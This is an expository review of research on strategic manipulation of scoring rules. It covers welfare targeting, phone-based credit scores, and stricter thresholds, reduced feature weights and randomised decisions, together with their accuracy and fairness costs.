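By a rough calculation, about 3 million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. That is about one person for every three who should have qualified according to the surveys. If all 3 million were ineligible and everyone who should have qualified did, a quarter of the people below the threshold did not belong there. But Camacho and Conover had no separate measure of how poor the people with changed scores were. They acknowledge that lowering the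 scores could have done good if those people were in need.

Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) give stronger evidence that Colombia's score became worse at identifying the poor. They estimate that close to a fifth of the people with subsidised health insurance were ineligible and got it by answering the interviewers strategically. Better-off households gained more from such answers, so the manipulation weakened the link between the score and need.

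Most studies in other countries show only that the features changed. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) find that households in Georgia bunch at a threshold in the country's welfare score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in Indonesia by Banerjee and colleagues. In that study, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey.

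### Loans based on phone use

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere offer small loans through phone apps, using credit scores based partly on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report two signs that people respond to these scores. In a case covered by Bloomberg, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named getting larger loans as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts.

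Neither example shows how much worse the scores became at predicting repayment. The fraud shows only that a lender lost money to one person. The savers may not have been gaming the rule, because someone who saves to qualify for a loan may also become more able to repay it.

Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect on prediction in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to a formula. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use made them look like high earners. The researchers already knew each participant's income from a survey, and a week of different phone use did not change that income, so they could compare each payment with the one the participant should have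 received.

### Measuring the cost of manipulation

Before testing such formulas, Björkegren and colleagues measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants earned the same whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, each participant got a random reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Some rewards were negative, so participants earned more by doing less. Randomisation let the researchers attribute differences in behaviour to the rewards.

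In their model, person $i$ does behaviour $k$ this often:

$$x_{ik} = \bar{x}_{ik} + \frac{\gamma_i\,\beta_k}{c_k},$$

where $\bar{x}_{ik}$ is her natural level, $\beta_k$ is the reward for each action, $c_k$ is the cost of manipulating this behaviour, and $\gamma_i$ is her gaming ability. This is Frankel and Kartik's linear model with a separate cost for each behaviour. The less people respond to a given reward, the higher the estimated cost. The table shows some of the costs from Björkegren and colleagues' latest appendix, along with what they imply for someone with a gaming ability of 1.

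| Behaviour | Estimated $c_k$ | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 US cent each | Cost of ten extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Getting a text from a different person | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

The last column follows from the model's assumption that changing a behaviour by $d$ actions costs $c_k d^2/2$. More complex behaviours, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

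The pattern is plausible, but some of the estimates are uncertain. For example, in a simple regression, a reward of 1 cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. The estimation method also pulls responses towards zero, which raises the estimated costs.

People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it 9 percent easier on average, but the researchers could not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th percentile. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people once there was a reward for them, so a rule that uses those behaviours loses the most information.

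Asking people to guess the costs would have been cheaper than measuring them by experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still got most of the benefit of using the measured costs when predicting income, but none when predicting intelligence.

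### Fitting a rule to behaviour it has not yet caused

A standard regression fits its weights to people's natural behaviour. The manipulation-robust method instead predicts how each person would behave under every candidate set of weights, and chooses the set that would then give the smallest error:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; \sum_i \left(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\left[\bar{x}_{ik} + \frac{\gamma_i\,\beta_k}{c_k}\right]\right)^2.$$

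Here $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get and $\alpha$ is a constant. Without the last term in the square brackets, this would be an ordinary regression.

People differ in their ability to game the rule, so a large weight on an easily changed behaviour adds noise to the prediction. Because the researchers do not know each person's ability exactly, they average the error over random draws from its estimated distribution.

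For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Under the cost estimates, this deduction would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text sent, which would reduce the number sent by about 3 a week. It kept most of the weight on calls (0.542 cents), which are harder to manipulate, and replaced texts received with texts in the evening.

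### What happened when people saw the formula

In the final stage, the experiment randomly assigned each participant to a standard or a robust rule, and randomly determined whether she saw the formula or only the kind of person it rewarded. Those who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed what they would earn. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common form of regression that drops the least useful features. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours. The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over targets such as income, intelligence and marital status.

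| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly better than the robust rule when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, from $3.78 to $4.64. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's ($p = 0.021$), and only 9.3 percent higher than the standard rule's error when hidden. For income alone, the difference between the disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

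People needed the formula to manipulate effectively. When they saw it, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39 percent when they had to guess.

Unlike most of the evidence from Medicare and Colombia, these results measure prediction errors directly. Some of the error could come from paying everyone too much, which a lower constant would fix. But average payments under the disclosed rules were only $0.42 apart, so most of the difference in error between those rules probably comes from paying the wrong people.

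However, phone behaviour explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence, so even without manipulation, the rules for predicting them were barely better than paying everyone the same amount. Lenders who use stronger predictors could lose more information to manipulation, and the experiment can't show how much they would keep.

The model was also better at ranking the rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. It predicted $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so manipulation harmed that rule much less than predicted.

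Björkegren and colleagues also simulated refitting the standard rule repeatedly. After about four rounds it performed nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it would have without any refitting.

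## Can a stricter threshold undo the manipulation, and who pays for it?

In the Nairobi experiment, Björkegren and colleagues made their rule more robust by changing its weights. A simpler remedy is to keep the weights and raise the score that people need. Early work on strategic classification mostly took this approach, in which the decision maker works out how much people will raise their scores through manipulation and increases the threshold by the same amount.

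### Moving the bar

Suppose a firm scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose natural score is at least 60 are qualified. The job is worth 25 to every applicant and each extra point costs 2.5, so nobody will raise their score by more than 10 points. If the firm hires everyone who scores 60 or more, applicants with natural scores from 50 to 60 will raise their scores to 60 and be hired. If it sets the threshold at 70, only applicants with natural scores of at least 60 will reach it. The firm then hires the same people it would have hired if manipulation were impossible.

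*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves this for any rule that adds up weighted features, provided that each unit of a feature costs the same as the one before. Let $b$ be the threshold the firm would use if nobody responded, $g$ the value of acceptance, $w_j$ the weight of feature $j$ and $c_j$ its cost per unit. The new threshold is

$$b_s = b + g \max_j \frac{w_j}{c_j}.$$

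The last term is the most points an applicant can add before the effort exceeds the value of the job, using whichever feature gives the most points per unit of effort. In the earlier example with a work test and CV keywords, keywords have the largest ratio, 0.4, so someone who values the job at 25 can add 10 points.

A stricter threshold can undo the manipulation only if the scale extends far enough above the true cut-off. If scores stop at 100, a firm with a true cut-off of 95 can't require 105. Everyone must also be able to inflate their score by the same number of points.

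### What qualified applicants pay

At a threshold of 70, qualified applicants with natural scores between 60 and 70 have to manipulate their features to be hired. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale.

| Threshold | Unqualified people hired | Qualified people refused | Average cost of reaching the threshold for a qualified person, as a share of the job's value |
|---|---|---|---|
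| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | 3% |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | 28% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 doesn't change the total applicants spend on manipulation, but it shifts the spending from 100 unqualified people to 100 qualified ones.

The last column is what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the *social burden* of a rule $f$:

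$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

This measure is the average, over people with a good outcome ($y=1$), of the minimum cost of changing their features enough to be accepted. It includes people who decide not to make the change, so it doesn't depend on whether people respond rationally.

Milli and colleagues prove that a decision maker who gains accuracy by allowing for manipulation always increases the social burden. They assume that people need more resources to look more likely to have a good outcome, and none to look less likely. Every rule is then equivalent to a threshold on that likelihood, and the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one that ignores manipulation. Reaching a higher threshold never takes fewer resources. If the higher threshold changes the decision maker's accuracy, it must also exclude somebody who found the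 old one worth reaching, so that person now needs more resources to be accepted.

The assumption leaves out some ways around the trade-off. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that a student can raise her admissions test score by taking a course but can't change last year's grades. A college that relies on the grades may be able to gain accuracy without burdening qualified students.

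The decision maker can also raise the threshold only partway. In the table, a threshold of 65 removes half of the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues suggest such a compromise for aid organisations after a disaster, because the people who need help may find it very hard to change their features, but money given to people who game the rule can't go to others who need it. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

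A compromise threshold can remain unchanged when the firm refits its rule. At a threshold of 65, the people who end up with a score of exactly 65 have natural scores from 55 to 65, and half of them are qualified. If the firm weighs both kinds of error equally, it has no reason to refuse them. Any threshold between 65 and 70 is therefore a fixed point. Milli and colleagues show that the fixed points in their model also form a range, and that the highest is the most accurate.

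### One threshold for two groups

Now suppose that half of the applicants are rich and can raise their scores by up to 15 points, while the other half are poor and can raise theirs by up to 5. Natural scores are spread evenly in both groups, and the true cut-off is still 60. The right threshold would be 75 for rich applicants and 65 for poor ones.

| Threshold | Qualified poor applicants refused | Unqualified rich applicants hired |
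|---|---|---|
| 65 | none | natural scores 50 to 60 |
| 70 | natural scores 60 to 65 | natural scores 55 to 60 |
| 75 | natural scores 60 to 70 | none |

With 500 people in each group, the firm makes 50 mistakes at any of these thresholds. Moving the threshold between 65 and 75 only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, and going below 65 or above 75 adds mistakes. The uniform cut in Medicare Advantage scores has the same weakness.

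Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whatever weight the decision maker gives to the two kinds of error. A sensible threshold wrongly accepts only people from the group with lower costs and wrongly refuses only people from the group with higher costs, so its mistakes always add to the advantage the lower-cost group already had. The same is true of rules with several features if costs are linear.

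How the cost of raising a score changes along the scale can determine which group the errors fall on. Hu and colleagues show this for groups of equal size whose scores are spread evenly, where one group's costs are a constant multiple of the other's. If each point costs more than the last, people near the top can't raise their scores much, so the two groups differ less there in how much they can gain. The strictest threshold then produces the fewest errors, all of them rejections of qualified people from the disadvantaged group. If each point costs less than the last, the most lenient threshold produces the fewest errors.

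Separate thresholds for each group would fix the example, but Hu and colleagues note that decision makers can rarely treat people differently by group, especially if the law protects the group. Requiring equal acceptance rates instead is risky. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Estornell and colleagues that a rule trained to meet such a requirement can have a larger gap between groups than an unconstrained rule once people respond to it.

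Qualified people from the poorer group also pay more when they do get in. If manipulation costs one group $\kappa$ times as much as the other, and qualified people in both have the same features, then the difference between their social burdens is

$$(\kappa - 1) \times \text{burden on the group with lower costs}.$$

Milli and colleagues call this the *social gap*. In the example, where $\kappa$ is 3, the gap grows from 4 percent of the job's value at a threshold of 65 to 37.5 percent at a threshold of 75.

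Groups can bear unequal burdens even when raising a score costs them the same. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They therefore have to raise their scores more to reach the threshold, and a stricter threshold widens the difference in burden. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed a fixed cost per point and tried several values for it.

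### How a subsidy can backfire

Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone but the decision maker worse off, even when unequal costs cause the errors. Such a subsidy might pay part of the fee for a test preparation course.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size. Converted to a scale of 100, the true cut-off is 40 for the advantaged group and 30 for the disadvantaged group, whose scores understate their ability. Without a subsidy, the decision maker does best with a threshold of 39.8. This classifies everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly, but wrongly accepts advantaged people with natural scores from 27.2 to 40.

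When the decision maker can also choose a subsidy, it pays 44 percent of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold to 54.6. It then classifies everyone in the advantaged group correctly but rejects qualified members of the disadvantaged group with scores from 30 to 34.8. No one in either group gains. Disadvantaged applicants who are still accepted spend more than before. By the example's cost formula, one with a natural score of 35 used to spend 47 percent of what acceptance was worth to her and now spends 99 percent, even after the subsidy. Advantaged applicants face the higher threshold without a subsidy.

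The subsidy does this by reducing the errors the decision maker makes with a strict threshold. Without it, a threshold of 54.6 would shut out disadvantaged people with scores from 30 to 43, and the decision maker would make slightly more errors than at 39.8. With the subsidy, far fewer of these people fall short, so the higher threshold becomes the better choice.

Hu and colleagues say that a decision maker can avoid this by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. That takes some restraint, because if the threshold stayed at 39.8, the subsidy would also let in unqualified members of the disadvantaged group, with scores from 23 to 30. In some cases, both groups and the decision maker would prefer that nobody could manipulate their features.

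The result also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse, the steps that actually make a rejected person qualified, but not the cost of manipulation. Under some assumptions about costs, this subsidy helps the decision maker, and a large enough one narrows the gap between groups in how many people take those steps.

### When the extra points are real

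So far, the money that applicants spend has been wasted. Milli and colleagues concede that the burden may be acceptable if the rule leads unqualified people to improve. In the running example, suppose that an applicant who raises her score to 60 becomes as good a worker as one who started there. A threshold of 60 then produces no errors, and the 100 people with natural scores from 50 to 60 become qualified. A threshold of 70 also produces no errors, but it leads people between 60 and 70, who were already qualified, to improve instead of those who were unqualified.

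*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* replaces the sharp cut-off with a probability of success that rises with the score. People who change their features get the same probability as those who had those features from the start. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold lies between the one that ignores manipulation and the fully shifted one. If the firm ignores manipulation, people who change their features to reach the threshold have only an even chance of being qualified, so the firm is wrong about half of them. If it uses the fully shifted threshold, it rejects people who would probably have become qualified by reaching a slightly lower one.

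A decision maker may not know how much of the change is real. Under the same assumptions, the fully shifted threshold makes no more errors than the naive one, so it is the safer of the two for accuracy. A simulation with US income data suggests that it can still waste a lot of potential improvement.

| Rule | People who changed their features | People who became qualified | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
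| Ignores any response | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Assumes every response is gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The results varied. On data about law students, the rule that assumed gaming had an error rate of 30 percent, compared with 5 percent for the rule that ignored it.

These simulations assume that people who change their features also improve, because they draw each person's new outcome from the probability that goes with her new features. For the firm that hires people with glasses, this would mean that buying frames makes an applicant more able. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) is similarly optimistic about strategic responses, but only about true investments, such as studying for an exam, and not deceit, such as cheating on it. The burden of a strict threshold therefore brings some benefit only where the feature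 affects the outcome and people change it honestly.

### When the decision maker doesn't know the costs

The firm had to know that applicants could add 10 points to their scores before it could choose 70 as the threshold. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a decision maker who must commit to one rule without knowing how far applicants can raise their scores. Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment first, but some organisations can't because even one bad round would do too much harm.

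They calculate the damage for a population in which qualified and unqualified people are equally common and their scores follow two bell curves. Suppose the qualified average 70 and the unqualified 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. With a natural cut-off of 60, the firm is right about 97.7 percent of applicants. If it misjudges how many points they can afford by $\varepsilon$, its accuracy is

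$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{10-\varepsilon}{5}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{10+\varepsilon}{5}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error of 5 points in either direction brings accuracy down to 92 percent, and an error of 10 points brings it down to 75 percent.

Small errors in estimating the cost of manipulating a feature do the most harm when that cost is low, because the distance people can move is inversely proportional to it. If acceptance is worth 1 and each point costs 0.05 instead of 0.10, applicants can move up to 20 points instead of 10 before the cost exceeds the benefit. If each point costs 0.45 instead of 0.50, they can move about 2.2 points instead of 2.

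For any two different cost functions, however close, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld can also construct a population for which a rule that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. This worst case rules out a general guarantee but is weak evidence of how a typical lender or employer would fare.

A firm that sets a very high threshold to guard against easy manipulation may refuse qualified people, who also need to manipulate to clear it and may be unable to add as many points as the firm feared. Suppose the firm knows only that the most points applicants can add is somewhere between 5 and 15. If it prepares for 15 and sets the threshold at 75, its accuracy could be as low as 75 percent. At 70, its accuracy can't fall below 92 percent. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a rule by its worst result over all plausible assumptions about how hard manipulation is, and give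 algorithms for doing so with many features. The guaranteed accuracy falls as the range of plausible assumptions widens.

### When the rule changes the costs

Even if a firm has measured what manipulation costs applicants, those costs can change when it raises the threshold. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) models features that people buy from sellers, as students buy test preparation. Applicants buy only the cheapest points, so in equilibrium each feature's price is proportional to its weight in the rule. The sellers then set the price per point to maximize revenue.

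Suppose three unqualified applicants have natural scores of 55, 50 and 20, and each would pay up to 100 to get in. At a threshold of 60, they need 5, 10 and 40 more points. Sellers of points earn most by charging 10 per point, which brings in 150 from the first two applicants. The firm sees that applicants can afford 10 points and raises the threshold to 70. The three now need 15, 20 and 50 points, so none of them could get in at the old price. But sellers now earn most by halving the price to 5, which brings in 175 from the same two applicants. Both get in again, and the stricter threshold has only raised their combined spending.

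The effect is not always this complete, but Sommer and colleagues also find that raising the threshold does little in their simulations because sellers adjust their prices. They assume that sellers coordinate instead of undercutting each other, so real prices could be lower and manipulation easier. In the model, if the people a rule is meant to reject hold most of the money, sellers lower prices until those people can afford to get in. A rule therefore stays accurate only if the people it accepts tend to have larger budgets. Training for accuracy favours such rules, which raises a fairness concern.

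The cost of manipulation can also change some time after the decision rule does. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges making admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the following years, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's model, a college knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the rule it uses now. The college picks the rule that minimises the sum of this year's errors and next year's worst-case errors.

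They simulated two years of admissions based on test scores and activities, with 100 applicants a year. The table adds up both years.

| | Rule that ignores its effect on costs | Rule that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 49.7 | 34.2 |
| Unqualified people who manipulated | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| Qualified people who manipulated | 11.0 | 23.7 |

The forward-looking college made about one more mistake in the first year and 16 fewer in the second, when manipulation had become harder. The researchers chose the numbers that set how much the rule affects the later difficulty of manipulation, so the size of the gain is only an illustration. Much of the burden again fell on qualified applicants, more than twice as many of whom had to manipulate.

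## Should a decision maker give less weight to data that can be manipulated?

A stricter threshold leaves the weights in a rule unchanged and makes some qualified people manipulate their features to be accepted. Putting less weight on a manipulable feature reduces what anyone can gain by changing it. Frankel and Kartik argue that a decision maker who wants accurate decisions should give such a feature less weight than the data seem to justify, even if the data already include the manipulation.

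### Three weights for one feature

Suppose a college bases each student's scholarship on a test score. In the linear model introduced earlier, the score is $x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the student's natural score, $\gamma$ is her gaming ability and $\beta$ is the weight on the test. The college pays $y = \beta x + \beta_0$ and wants $y$ to match $\eta$. If it chooses the intercept $\beta_0$ so that payments are right on average, its error for a student is

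$$y - \eta = m\beta^2(\gamma - \mu_\gamma) - (1-\beta)(\eta - \mu_\eta),$$

where $\mu_\gamma$ and $\mu_\eta$ are the averages. The first term is noise from differences in gaming ability. The second appears because a weight below 1 passes on only part of the real differences between students. If natural scores and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the average squared error, as a share of the variance of natural scores, is

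$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4.$$

As before, $k$ is $m$ times the spread of gaming ability divided by the spread of natural scores. The weight affects the noise in two ways, because it determines how much students manipulate their scores and how strongly the college acts on those scores.

A naive college fits its rule to scores from before students responded. It sees no noise, so it minimises $(1-\beta)^2$ and chooses a weight of 1.

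A college that refits its rule does see the noise, but takes the amount of manipulation as given. Its weight settles at the fixed point found earlier, where

$$\beta + k^2\beta^3 = 1.$$

A college that can commit to a rule takes into account that its weight also determines the noise. It minimises $L(\beta)$ itself, which gives

$$\beta + 2k^2\beta^3 = 1.$$

Frankel and Kartik solve the case $k=1$. The table splits each rule's total error into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the college made the best linear use of the scores it gets. *Misallocation loss* is the extra error from using those scores in some other way.

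| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

The naive weight does no better than ignoring the test, even with the right intercept. A college that also kept its old intercept would do worse, because it would overpay students by the average amount of manipulation.

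Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from refitting. Commitment then reduces the error by another 9 percent. It also saves students effort. The average cost of manipulation in this model is proportional to $\beta^2$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts it by a quarter, while the average scholarship stays the same. The students who lose are mainly those with high gaming ability.

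### Why a small cut pays

At the fixed point, the college is already making the best use of its data, so changing the weight slightly does almost no harm. Lowering it also makes the data more informative. If the college lowers its weight by 0.01, information loss falls by about 0.0064 and misallocation loss rises by 0.0004.

The advantage shrinks as the cut gets larger. A cut of 0.1 reduces information loss by 0.064, ten times as much as before, but increases misallocation loss by 0.036, more than ninety times as much. The best weight is the one at which a further cut would increase misallocation loss by as much as it reduces information loss.

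Frankel and Kartik prove that the commitment weight is positive and lower than any positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between quality and gaming ability. When the two are uncorrelated, the commitment weight is close to the fixed point if manipulation is a minor problem, and falls towards 79 percent of it as manipulation becomes more severe.

### Why refitting does not find the best weight

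Suppose the college adopts the weight of 0.59 and then checks it against new data. Students now manipulate less, so their scores are more informative, and a regression on these data gives a weight of 0.74. An analyst who doesn't know why the college chose 0.59 would conclude that it is too low. If the college adopts 0.74, students manipulate more, and the next regression gives 0.64. Further refitting brings the weight back to 0.68.

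To find the better weight, the college needs to compare how each rule performs after people have responded to it. It could try both weights for a year and compare the errors, or it could measure how hard the data is to manipulate and predict the responses from that, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Nairobi.

Competition makes it harder to keep to the lower weight. Suppose there are many small colleges and students respond to the average weight. If every college uses 0.59, each has an error of 0.289. A single college that switches to 0.74 hardly affects how students prepare, so it still gets the more informative scores and, by making full use of them, cuts its error to 0.258. The others have the same reason to switch. Once all the colleges have adjusted, they use 0.68 and each has an error of 0.318.

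The loss depends on the number of colleges. If $n$ equally important colleges each commit to a weight, and $k=1$, each one's best choice solves

$$\beta + \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\beta^3 = 1.$$

A single college chooses a weight of 0.59, two choose 0.63 and ten choose 0.67. With $n$ colleges, each suffers the full loss from underusing its data but causes only $1/n$ of the reduction in manipulation.

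Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the fixed point in two ways. For a search engine, a large shopping site or a government programme, it is a mistake that the decision maker can correct alone. For competing banks or colleges, it is a prediction of how the market will use the data. In that case, regulation or collusion could make decisions more accurate, and more competition among colleges might make admissions decisions less accurate.

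### When the best weight is higher

"Less weight" here means less than the fixed-point weight, but it can still be more than the naive weight. Suppose that the correlation $\rho$ between natural scores and gaming ability is −0.8, so better students tend to have less gaming ability, and that $k$ is 0.2. Weaker students then catch up by manipulating more, so at the fixed point an extra point of natural ability adds only about 0.8 points to the score. The college has to give the score more weight to compensate. The fixed-point weight is 1.20, and the best weight is 1.14. In general, the best weight is above 1 if $2k < -\rho$.

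Commitment can matter far more in such cases. With $k = 0.27$ and a correlation of −0.99, the only fixed point has a weight of 3.4 and an error of 0.72. A weight of 1.6 reduces the error to 0.02, and even the naive weight of 1 does better than the fixed point if the intercept is right. But a correlation this strong would mean that quality almost entirely determines gaming ability, so a gain this large may not be typical.

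A decision maker who also wants to know gaming ability may need more weight than at the fixed point, because larger rewards reveal more about it. Suppose the college wants payments to match $(1-\kappa)\eta + \kappa\gamma$, where $\kappa$ is the importance of gaming ability. If the two qualities are uncorrelated, Frankel and Kartik find that the fixed point is too low when $\kappa$ exceeds

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{1+4m}-1}{2m}.$$

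This is 38 percent for $m=1$. If the college cares about both equally and both vary equally between students, the fixed-point weight is 0.59 and the best weight is 0.63.

The decision maker's aim can also change the answer. A firm that values the measured output itself, or a school that wants students to study for the test, has a reason to raise the weight on the data, while a government that cares about the effort people waste on manipulation has a reason to lower it further. Neither aim affects the fixed point, because matching decisions to quality is still best once people have acted.

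These results are for linear rules. Frankel and Kartik note that a nonlinear rule can typically do better, although linear rules are easier to commit to and check.

### Several features in one score

Lenders often rely on a score that another company calculates from several features. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that such a company can solve part of the commitment problem. In the model, the company sees the features and commits to a formula. The lender sees only the score and makes whatever decision it thinks best.

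The company can't help by reducing every weight in proportion, because if it halved them all, the lender would double the score and make the same decisions as before. The company must therefore choose weights that make the score the lender's best estimate of quality. With a single feature, it can't improve on the fixed point, because the lender can work out the feature from any linear score. With several features, it can improve on the fixed point by putting too little weight on some and too much on others. The lender knows that the weights are distorted but can't undo this, because it doesn't see the features separately.

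In the simplest version, feature $j$ is

$$x_j = \theta + \varepsilon_j + b_j\delta_j,$$

where $\theta$ is the borrower's quality, $\varepsilon_j$ is a natural error, $b_j$ is the weight on the feature and $\delta_j$ is the borrower's ability to manipulate it. If quality has a variance of 1 and these components are uncorrelated, the average squared error of the decision is

$$\Big(1-\sum_j b_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j \sigma_{\varepsilon,j}^2\, b_j^2 + \sum_j \sigma_{\delta,j}^2\, b_j^4,$$

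where $\sigma_{\varepsilon,j}$ and $\sigma_{\delta,j}$ are the standard deviations of the natural error and of manipulation ability.

In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally accurate without manipulation, and their natural errors each have a variance of 1. The ability to manipulate has a standard deviation of 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Solving the example gives these weights.

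| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can manipulate | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender can commit to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A lender that sees both features already puts less weight on the second one, and the scoring company widens the gap. A lender that could see the features behind this score would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289, so the score overweights the first feature and underweights the second. A lender that can commit doesn't need to make up for the lower weight on the second feature, so it reduces both weights.

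The gain in accuracy is tiny here. Manipulation adds 0.044 to the error. The score removes less than 0.001 of that, and full commitment removes about 0.002. Ball proves that the score does better than showing the lender everything in almost all cases with several features, but the improvement can be small.

Ball also works out which features the company should underweight most, compared with the weights that would fit the resulting data best. They are the ones with the lowest values of

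$$\tau_j = \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon,j}^3}{\sigma_{\delta,j}}.$$

A decision maker should underweight a feature if people differ widely in how easily they can manipulate it, or if its natural value is a very accurate guide to quality. Accurate features are underweighted because they would otherwise get large weights, which encourage manipulation. An accurate feature still gets more weight than an inaccurate one that is equally easy to manipulate.

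In credit scoring, borrowers can lower the share of their credit limit they use by spreading their spending over more cards, but they can't quickly lengthen their credit history. Frankel and Kartik suggest shifting weight from credit use to the length of the history if the history is harder to manipulate. The important factor is still how much people differ in their ability to change a feature.

Ball assumes a single scoring company and considers this a reasonable approximation for FICO, the dominant US credit scorer. Whether competing companies could keep to distorted weights remains an open question.

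### Random decisions when the answer is yes or no

Reducing the weight on a feature narrows the gap between the decisions for people with different values of that feature. This also works for a feature that people either have or lack. In the small model described earlier, where 40 percent of people have a feature naturally and the rest can fake it at a cost of 0.1, a decision maker who responds to the data has an average squared error of 0.24. If the decision maker instead commits to an estimate of 0.46 for people with the feature and 0.36 for people without it, faking gains no more than it costs. People then have no reason to fake the feature, and the error falls to 0.19.

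An employer who can only hire or reject can create a decision in between by hiring some people at random. Braverman and Garg give an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, while the other half are unqualified and have a value of 1. An applicant who moves from 1 to 2 gives up half of what acceptance is worth.

If the rule accepts everyone with a 2, all the unqualified applicants move up, and half of the decisions are wrong. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is no better. If the rule instead accepts everyone with a 2 and half of those with a 1, moving up raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 percent, which is worth no more than the cost of moving. Nobody moves, and the rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, so its accuracy is 75 percent.

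The gain is smaller if manipulation takes little money or effort. In the hiring example, if the employer commits to hiring only a tenth of the people with glasses, nobody buys frames, but accuracy rises only from 60 to 62 percent.

A firm can also randomize its decisions instead of setting a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with a true cut-off of 60, a threshold of 70 made no errors, but 100 qualified people had to spend half the job's value on average to reach it. Suppose instead that the chance of being hired rises steadily from zero at a score of 55 to 100 percent at 65. Each extra point adds 10 percentage points and costs a tenth of the job's value, so no one gains by manipulating. The firm makes about 25 errors among 1,000 applicants, but qualified applicants spend nothing.

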